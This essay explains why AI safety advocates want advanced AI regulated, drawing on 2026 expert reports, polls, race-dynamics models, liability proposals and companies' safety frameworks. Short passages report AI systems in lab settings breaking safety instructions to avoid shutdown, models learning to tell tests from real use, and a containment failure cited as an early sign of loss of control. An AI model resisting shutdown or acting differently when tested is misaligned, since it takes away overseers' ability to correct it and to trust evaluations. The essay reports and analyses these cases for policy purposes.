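# Why AI safety experts argue for regulating advanced AI

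## Who is calling for AI regulation, and what are they afraid of?

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means laws that limit how companies build, test, release or use AI systems. The sharpest dispute in late 2026 is over the most capable systems, which a handful of companies build. Safety advocates are researchers and campaigners who argue for binding limits on AI to prevent severe harm. They believe the companies will not protect the public well enough unless the law requires it, and they include several of the scientists who developed the underlying methods. Industry leaders, meaning the heads of the companies that build the most capable models or supply the chips for them, disagree among themselves, and some have asked for a slowdown too.

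### What AI can do in late 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write prose, program a computer, interpret a photograph and work through a chemistry problem, whereas older software did a single job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. They set up a large network of simple processing units, run text, images and other data through it, and let an algorithm adjust the strength of the connections when the network gets something wrong. Over time, the network picks up patterns that nobody programmed into it. Researchers still understand poorly what goes on inside the finished model, and much of the advocates' technical worry stems from this. A company can't find out how its own model will behave by reading the code, so it has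 to test the model and hope that the tests cover the cases that matter.

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot that only drafts an email, an agent can browse the web, write and run programs, operate a whole computer and hand work to other agents, so its mistakes can cause harm before anyone has checked its work. Alignment is how closely a system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their wishes. Advocates see the containment failure involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as a small warning of such a loss of control.

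The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), with data up to May, is the most useful public snapshot of what the models can do. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The best models' scores rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% on a test of doctoral-level science, and from 19% in January 2025 to 88% on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning. The panel also cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that agents can finish, measured by the time a person would need, doubled every four to seven months. If that rate continues, the panel expects agents to soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

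Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, and parts of it are already in place. According to the United Nations panel, developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. In one set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. The panel considers these results a lower bound because models have improved since. If AI systems did all of this research, each generation of models would speed up development of the next, leaving people less time to test and correct each one. The panel reports that some forecasters expect this, but it gives no date.

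### Two meanings of "AI power"

People who warn about the growing power of AI may mean that the systems are becoming more capable, or that their owners are gaining power over everyone else. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, connected the two concerns at its United Nations launch briefing. He argued that intelligence gives power and that reckless or ambitious people could abuse it.

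Fears about AI need to be distinguished because a remedy for one can worsen another. If engineers solved alignment completely, so that every model did exactly what its owner asked, nobody would need to fear loss of control, but an owner with bad intentions would have a tireless and perfectly obedient workforce. If every company released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, no firm could keep the technology to itself. But the developer of an open-weight model has almost no means of preventing misuse, meaning harm done by people who use the model for crime or attack.

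In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that AI could help firms create or preserve monopolies and help politicians strengthen their hold on power against opponents, and that these dangers get too little public attention. Computing power for AI is already concentrated in two countries, with 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States in 2025 and 15% in China.

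### The advocates, and how far each would go

Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Geoffrey Hinton, emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, shared computing's Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's models. They were the two most cited computer scientists in 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Their standing makes it hard to dismiss the whole camp as ignorant of the technology, though being skilled at building neural networks does not make someone reliable at predicting their effects on society.

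Three organisations do much of the campaigning. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, does research and advocacy on what it calls societal-scale risk. The Future of Life Institute is also a nonprofit. Hendrix (2023) pointed out in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* that Elon Musk funded and advised the institute at the time of its best-known letter. Musk started his own AI company that same year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley, is among the oldest groups in the field and the most pessimistic of the three.

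People calling for AI regulation want different laws. The mildest proposal, disclosure, would require companies to publish their safety tests and report accidents, but let them release what they like. A stricter rule would add a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks the developer's models or practices. Under licensing, a company could build or release a model only with a regulator's permission, which is roughly how governments treat medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reports that one of the so-called godfathers of AI made this comparison in the Financial Times in October 2026.

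Some groups go beyond licensing and want to pause or stop the development of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023 and by 2025 was collecting signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at almost every intellectual task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the case for one, arguing that it would work only if it bound every relevant company and government, since anyone left outside could carry on. Bengio's position is harder to classify, partly because he chairs two scientific bodies that make no recommendations. Speaking for himself, he told Transformer that countries have a rational interest in an agreement that binds both them and their rivals, as they had with nuclear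 weapons.

A different group of researchers concentrates on harm that AI already does, such as discrimination by biased systems, surveillance, and the mistreatment of workers. Many of them favour regulation as strongly as any safety advocate does, but the two groups disagree about what to regulate first. A rule against discrimination applies to a particular use of AI, such as a hiring decision, and can often build on existing law; the United Nations panel observes that most jurisdictions already forbid the discrimination that a biased system can produce. There is little existing law on loss of control, and a rule against it has to apply to the model itself, possibly before anyone has used it. The two groups also compete for attention, which has soured relations. The first footnote of the 2023 pause letter cites a well-known paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru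 and two co-authors. Within days, the four responded publicly that the letter ignored the people whom AI systems were already hurting.

### From the pause letter to the reports of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, came out on 22 March 2023 and gathered 31,810 signatures. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The signatories also proposed permanent measures, including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes. They did not ask for a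 halt to AI research in general. None of the leading laboratories paused.

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories at the launch, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell. The heads of three companies building these systems also signed (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), but none of Meta's leaders did.

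The sentence contains no specific demands, which helps explain why such a wide range of people signed it. A chief executive could sign it and continue training larger models. The Center for AI Safety wanted to show that serious people took the danger seriously, and it succeeded, but the statement offers little support for any particular law.

In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and commissioned a regular review of the evidence. The second full edition of that review, the *International AI Safety Report*, appeared in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote it, with Bengio as chair. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, nominated members of an advisory panel that commented on the drafts. The 29 countries include China but not the United States. Reviewers from Anthropic,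 Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also read drafts, but the writers had the final say on the text.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into misuse, malfunction and wider disruption of society, and they grade the evidence for each. They regard fraud and fake sexual imagery as well documented, though nobody has good figures for how common they are. Criminals and state-backed groups use AI in real cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological weapons is more indirect. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. Bengio and colleagues judge that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They also report that models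 had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which made good test results weaker evidence of safety.

Those findings only go up to December 2025. The report also advocates less than its chairman's reputation might suggest. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may leave people exposed if they wait for proof, or lock in rules that do not work if they act early.

The UN General Assembly created the panel behind the second report of 2026. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July, days before a conference of governments in Geneva. Ressa said at the United Nations briefing that the members had written it in about a month and a half. She said they had to agree on the contents, so the text moved toward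 the centre, and she called it the floor of their concern. A note in the report more cautiously describes a broad consensus, with no member bound to every point.

The United Nations panel found that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results the companies choose to share. The panel went further than the February report on control. It wrote that reliable ways to keep control over highly autonomous systems are lacking, that there is no scientific guarantee agents will follow instructions, and that systems in laboratory settings have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It called agents a "step change" for governance because existing institutions assume that a person checks the output before it takes effect. Like the February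 report, the panel's report recommends no policy.

These are not two independent confirmations, because Bengio chairs both efforts, at least two other scientists (Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf) took part in both, and both summarise other people's studies. They are valuable because scientists vetted the claims. The UN panel includes scientists from the United States, China and Russia, and this group was willing to put its name to the claims about control.

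### How widely people share the fears

AI researchers' estimates of the risk depend heavily on the question they are asked. The most quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One version of its central question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 replies to this version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

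Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part in the survey. He objected that many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who already believed in the threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Another weakness is that only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited answered, and nobody knows whether those who didn't were less worried than those who did. Self-selection can change such results a great deal. When the organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk put almost the same question to their audience beforehand, the median answer was around 50%.

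Open-ended questions seem to give different results. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey in which 3% of researchers raised existential risk when asked for their worries. The post is a weak source because it appears on an unsigned website. Even if the figure is right, it is compatible with the 5% median, because a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still mention misinformation first.

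For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a more careful method in late 2025, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities. Concentration of power was also among the five most severe risks. Even with practical safeguards in place, the experts put five risks above 10%.

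These percentages sound far worse than the 5% of 2023, but they measure something much milder. In the study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and Saeri and colleagues concede that some experts may have been thinking mainly of financial losses. They also describe the results as summaries of belief and don't claim that events will match them. The study is better evidence on who is responsible for preventing harm. The experts thought that users and the general public were the most exposed to harm, and that developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators had the strongest duty to prevent it.

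Many Americans are worried too. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, conducted on 24–28 September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Asked whether AI development in the United States was too fast, about right or too slow, 64% said too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% said too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competition with China.

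The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The word "potentially" makes agreement easy, and the poll followed a run of news about rogue agents. A more informative question made respondents choose which of two threats concerned them more, and 52% picked people who use AI to harm humanity while 33% picked autonomous agents. When asked what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

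Liberals and conservatives are beginning to differ in how much they worry that AI might end humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried. By 2026 the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. 86% would require developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, while 9% were opposed. Pollsters often ask about safety without mentioning any tradeoff. This question mentioned delay, but nobody asked the same people whether they would accept higher prices or job losses.

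## Why do advocates say the market will not make AI safe?

Markets make many products safer without much help from a regulator. A toaster that catches fire brings its maker lawsuits and lost customers, so manufacturers have a reason to make safe ones. Safety advocates argue that this mechanism fails for frontier models because much of the harm would fall on outsiders, a company can't pay for a very large disaster, a company that delays a release loses ground to its rivals, and buyers can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one. They conclude that even without careless or greedy executives, a sensible company serving its owners' interests would spend too little on safety.

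### Why a sensible company might skip a test

An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. When someone uses an AI system to make fake sexual images of a neighbour, the neighbour suffers, while the developer and the user both get what they wanted. Bengio and colleagues call this a typical market failure because the cost of developing the product does not include the harm to victims. They add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, the victims of a cyberattack planned with a chatbot's help may never learn which model the attacker used.

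Courts can make a developer pay damages for some of the harm it causes, but they can't collect more than the company has. Limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested, so once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, a bigger one costs them nothing extra.

In an invented example, a developer can run a $5 billion safety test that would cut the chance of its new model causing a $3 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Half a percentage point of $3 trillion is $15 billion, so society gains three times what the test costs. But the company is worth $300 billion, and its owners can't lose more than that. The test saves them only half a percentage point of $300 billion, or $1.5 billion, which is less than it costs, so they skip it.

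That $1.5 billion already covers lost customers and a ruined reputation as well as damages, because together they cannot cost the owners more than the whole company. A richer company would have more reason to run the test, which would just pay for itself if the company were worth $1 trillion and the disaster cost it everything. But if victims could prove who was responsible in only one disaster out of four, even a company with unlimited money would expect the test to save it only $3.75 billion in damages.

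Customers could close the gap by paying more for a tested model, but they would have to know which models are worth the higher price. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 with used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so the seller of a good car gets nothing extra for its quality. Safety is even harder for buyers to judge in an AI model. In the example, the untested model causes no disaster 99% of the time and the tested model 99.5%, a difference no customer could notice in daily use.

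Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has suggested that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two. He argued that they have the expertise and an incentive to keep one another honest (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). But they would also have an incentive to exaggerate a rival's faults, so someone neutral would still have to judge the findings.

### What a rival changes

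Now suppose the company has a competitor, and both are richer than before, at $1.2 trillion each, so that running the test saves a company $6 billion in expected losses. Either company would run it if it had the market to itself. But the test takes three months, and whichever company releases first during that time takes $4 billion of profit from the other. The table shows one company's gain or loss, in billions of dollars, compared with both skipping the test.

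| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | +1 | −3 |
| Company skips | +4 | 0 |

Each company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does, so both skip, although each would have been $1 billion better off if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that binds both companies moves them from both skipping (bottom right of the table) to both testing (top left), which is why an executive can sincerely ask for a rule and still refuse to slow down alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same result for AI, where every company ends up investing less in safety than it would like and their relative positions hardly change.

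*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked if he would support a pause that all his rivals were sure to join, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. An anonymous expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues expected competition to make companies release models even when they knew internally that outsized harm was probable.

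An agreement among companies would not solve the whole problem. If both companies in the table were worth $300 billion, each would lose $3.5 billion by testing even if the other tested too. They would have no reason to agree to the test, however much they trusted each other, because most of the benefit would go to people outside the two companies.

### The race to the precipice

The best-known formal version of the argument, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates ChatGPT by nine years. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between zero and a maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the winner's safety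 level, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

A team that wins with a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, a losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. In the first case they considered, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety slightly is a little more likely to win. It also makes disaster a little more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n among n evenly matched teams. Adding teams therefore reduces this added risk of disaster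 without changing how much a team improves its chance of winning by lowering its safety. The teams settle at a safety level of μ/(en), where μ is the maximum capability and e is the enmity, or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

The danger also depends on what the teams know. Putting an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

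| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

It is dangerous for teams to know where they stand in the race, because they use that knowledge to decide when to gamble. A team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by taking risks. A leader can take every precaution when its margin is comfortable, but has to cut its own safety to stay in front when it sees a rival close behind.

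Adding teams can sometimes make disaster less likely. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does, extra teams make it more likely that the winner is very capable and didn't need to cut corners. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2.1% to 0.5%.

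The result rests on a few strong assumptions. Cutting safety must actually speed a team up, and the first team must take the whole prize. The teams must also mind losing, because at zero enmity the danger disappears however many teams there are. Each team chooses only once, so none can slow down in response to a rival that does. The percentages are calculated from the model, not from data, so they can't serve as forecasts. Unlike the $5 billion test, though, the model shows how teams could knowingly risk a disaster that would leave all of them with nothing.

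A little experimental evidence suggests that players behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that safety choices depended on the opponent's behaviour and on who was ahead. However, the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and the races were short and simple. The experiment also covered only the risks that unsafe players posed to themselves, not the risks to others.

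### Models in which rivals hold back

Later work partly reverses the finding about information. In the July 2026 paper that quotes Hassabis and Amodei, Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia modelled two companies that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. Every advance raises the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If each can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If the news travels slowly enough, racing forever can become the stable outcome, which makes disaster certain.

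Transparency hurts in Armstrong's model and helps in Fudenberg and Koh's because the companies learn different things. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are and can respond only by gambling, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn whether a rival has stopped and can respond by stopping too. Even in the second model, transparency can backfire, because fast detection tempts each company to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. When the two only half trust each other, this waiting can keep them from both stopping early.

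The same two economists went further in September. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the leading company's capability gets ahead of that research. Self-interest can restrain the companies without government intervention in this model, depending on how dangerous racing is, measured as a hazard rate. The thresholds depend on α, the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit; β, the rate at which a rival's progress lowers it; and g, the speed of safety research as a fraction of full-speed development. Lasting restraint is impossible if the hazard rate is below (1 − g)(α − β). Racing regardless of what happens is no longer an equilibrium if the hazard rate is above (1 − g)α, but pacing still is. Between the two values, the companies may end up either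 racing or pacing.

In one example, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both companies would be better off if they both slowed down. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing, so neither wants to slow down first. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds and makes it easier to slow down.

This is a better theoretical case for leaving companies alone than any their chief executives have offered, but it has limits. Companies weigh only their own lost profits, so they could keep racing at a level of risk that everyone else would find intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if companies also bore some of society's losses. Restraint gets harder when companies hide their newest models, because a company that cheats can build a lasting lead before anyone finds out. To detect cheating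 sooner, Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with employee-like access.

The most detailed attempt to quantify the race is *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan separated two reasons for racing. Each company counts only part of the danger that its speed adds, and each hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early. He modeled three companies as they move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

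| Situation | Computing power spent on more capable models | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One holds back, two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan took the 75% as an input from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and also set the racing companies' 50% in advance, so the comparisons between rows are more informative than the levels. A single company that restrains itself achieves 27% of what a common rule would. The common rule here serves only the companies' joint profit and ignores harm to anyone outside the industry, but it still cuts a 25% chance of catastrophe to about 4% by nearly halting capability research for years. A milder rule that limits the delay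 to one year achieves much less.

Gan's results also suggest that requiring safety work without limiting speed would leave much of the risk in place. When he raised the share of computing power that every company devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75% to 54%, because the companies raced faster. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge on safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that it too might lower the risk but wouldn't slow the race.

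Gan mostly agrees with Armstrong about the number of competitors. He found a 53% chance of catastrophe with two companies and 81% with four. He also found that if every company published its capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead and the race would disappear. In practice, though, companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

### "The market forces are already there"

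Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia reject the claim that the market will not make AI safe. On 15 September 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that people won't want agents that are "misaligned with them and that don't do what they ask", and that this gives every company a strong reason to improve alignment. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that his example was Muse, an agent that Meta had delayed over safety and security concerns without waiting for anyone else to do the same. He also described trust and alignment as quickly becoming the most important capabilities (Kanchwala, *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*).

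Zuckerberg also pointed to the "significant liability" that companies face for harm. Huang told a conference the same day that "the market forces are already there" and that no new laws were necessary, Huamani reports. He said a company that notices its product is unsafe should pause and fix it, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can".

This is partly right, because a bank won't hand its accounts to an agent that ignores instructions, and the developer that fixes this will win the bank's business. The liability argument also works better for very large companies. Meta passed $1 trillion in market value in 2021 and Nvidia did in 2023, and in the invented example, a company that size would have enough to lose that it would pay for the test.

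But Zuckerberg's argument covers only harm to the customer. An agent that does exactly what a fraudster asks is well aligned with its customer, and the people it defrauds have no say in the purchase. With Muse, the customer is the one at risk, and a shopper whose agent leaks a password will blame Meta. The delay is therefore good evidence that companies fix faults their users would notice, but little evidence about how they would handle rare disasters that would mostly hurt strangers.

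Huang's rule also works only if the company can tell that something is wrong. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He is better placed than most to judge, and his company would profit from the opposite conclusion.

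Many people inside the companies evidently doubt that market forces are enough. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, though they did not say it was necessary yet. The signatories included Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026).

Huang disagrees about the danger as well as the economics. He told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. His answer covered only the end of the world within four years, while the advocates' argument also applies to smaller or later disasters. The argument would fail if the chance of any disaster were zero, because a safety test would then be worth nothing. In the invented example, the test is worth its price to society if it prevents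 the $3 trillion disaster in one case out of 600.

### Can companies race to the top?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that competition can damage safety but thinks it can also help, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, publishes its methods, and attracts staff who care about such practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always then take more interest in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

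This could work where a few hundred researchers are scarce enough to bargain with their employers. In the invented example, the $300 billion company would need to gain $3.5 billion in recruitment, sales and goodwill to recover the loss on the test, or $7.5 billion if a rival were waiting to release first. A cheap, visible practice such as publishing a safety report might easily pay for itself this way. A long delay to look for a problem that may not exist probably wouldn't, and outsiders might never hear about the delay.

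Amodei is the best-known champion of the race to the top, but his evidence for it comes mostly from his own experience in hiring. Companies' record on their voluntary promises is a better test. He also concedes a conflict in the strategy, because a company does most to raise others' standards when it leads the field, but leading speeds everyone up. He doesn't offer the race to the top as a substitute for law. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and asks for legislation, including limits on speed.

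### Liability and insurance instead of a regulator

If companies don't pay for the harm they cause, the law could make them pay. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, developed this idea in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In most American injury cases, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. This is difficult when nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a system whose makers don't fully understand it. Weil proposes that courts treat training and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then face strict liability, meaning they would pay for the harm however careful they had been.

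Even under strict liability, a catastrophe could cause more damage than a company can pay for. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation, in cases of smaller harm where the same fault could have caused a catastrophe. The court would set them to reflect the catastrophe the developer risked.

In the invented example, suppose the model is ten times as likely to cause a small accident as the $3 trillion disaster, so the test cuts the chance of a small accident from 10% to 5%. The company could pay only $300 billion towards the disaster, leaving $2.7 trillion uncovered. At a 1% chance, that is an expected loss of $27 billion. If courts charged the company $270 billion for a small accident, it would expect to pay the same $27 billion, and running the test would save it half of that, or $13.5 billion. Adding the $1.5 billion the test already saved, the total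 is $15 billion, which equals the gain to society. The company would then run the test even if doing so lost it $4 billion in profit to a rival.

Liability is attractive because no official has to know which tests work. The developer knows its model best and can choose the cheapest way to make it safer, whereas a regulator's checklist might be out of date within months. Liability also leaves a company free to move fast if it has solved the problem.

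The sums required are a serious obstacle, though. A court would have to charge $270 billion for an accident that did little damage, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. The charge also depends on how much more likely small accidents are than the disaster. If they were only five times as likely, it would have to be $540 billion, which is more than the company has. If the disaster came first, there would be no earlier case in which to impose the charge.

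Weil also wants legislatures to require developers to carry insurance. A developer would then pay for its risk before any accident, and one that ran the test could expect a lower premium. But the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, together hold less than $1 trillion in capital, so nobody could sell cover for the full $3 trillion. Insurers also normally base premiums on past claims, and there are none for a catastrophe that has never happened. They would have to inspect the models instead, with much the same access that advocates want for outside auditors.

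Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much liability might reduce the risk. When each company takes into account all the danger it adds for itself and its rivals, the chance of catastrophe in the model falls from 75% to 33%, compared with 6% under a common rule. Liability to the public would restrain companies further, because the model leaves out the public's losses. But liability could not deter a company that thinks the risk is zero, and courts could not award damages after human extinction.

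For this reason, advocates who fear loss of control want someone to check a model before its release, and many of them also want stricter liability. The United States combines the two for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry insurance and caps what they owe after an accident. A federal regulator also decides whether a reactor may run.

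## How well have companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

If competition makes AI companies spend too little on safety, the effect should show in how they treat their voluntary commitments, which are safety promises that no law enforces. AI companies have made many since 2023, and their record is fair on those that require little sacrifice. But four leading developers have weakened a more demanding promise, which is to stop building or releasing a model that they can't make safe. On the other hand, several companies held back models or abilities in the autumn of 2026 when no law forced them to, which is evidence against the claim that self-regulation can't work.

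### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a document in which a company lists the dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. In its announcement of the third version, Anthropic (2026) describes the core of the policy as if-then commitments, which require the company to bring in stricter safeguards if a model passes a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. A model passes one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic effects.

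The company tests each new model to see whether it has reached a threshold. If it has, the promised response usually combines filters that block dangerous requests with security measures that stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says a framework should also commit the company to pause if it can't get adequate safeguards working. Advocates care most about the promise to pause, because a company that keeps it could fall behind its competitors.

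The testing step has proved harder than Anthropic expected. Its models began passing most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards anyway in uncertain cases like this one. It first switched them on in May 2025.

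### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, protecting model weights, sharing information about risks and labelling AI-generated sound and images.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

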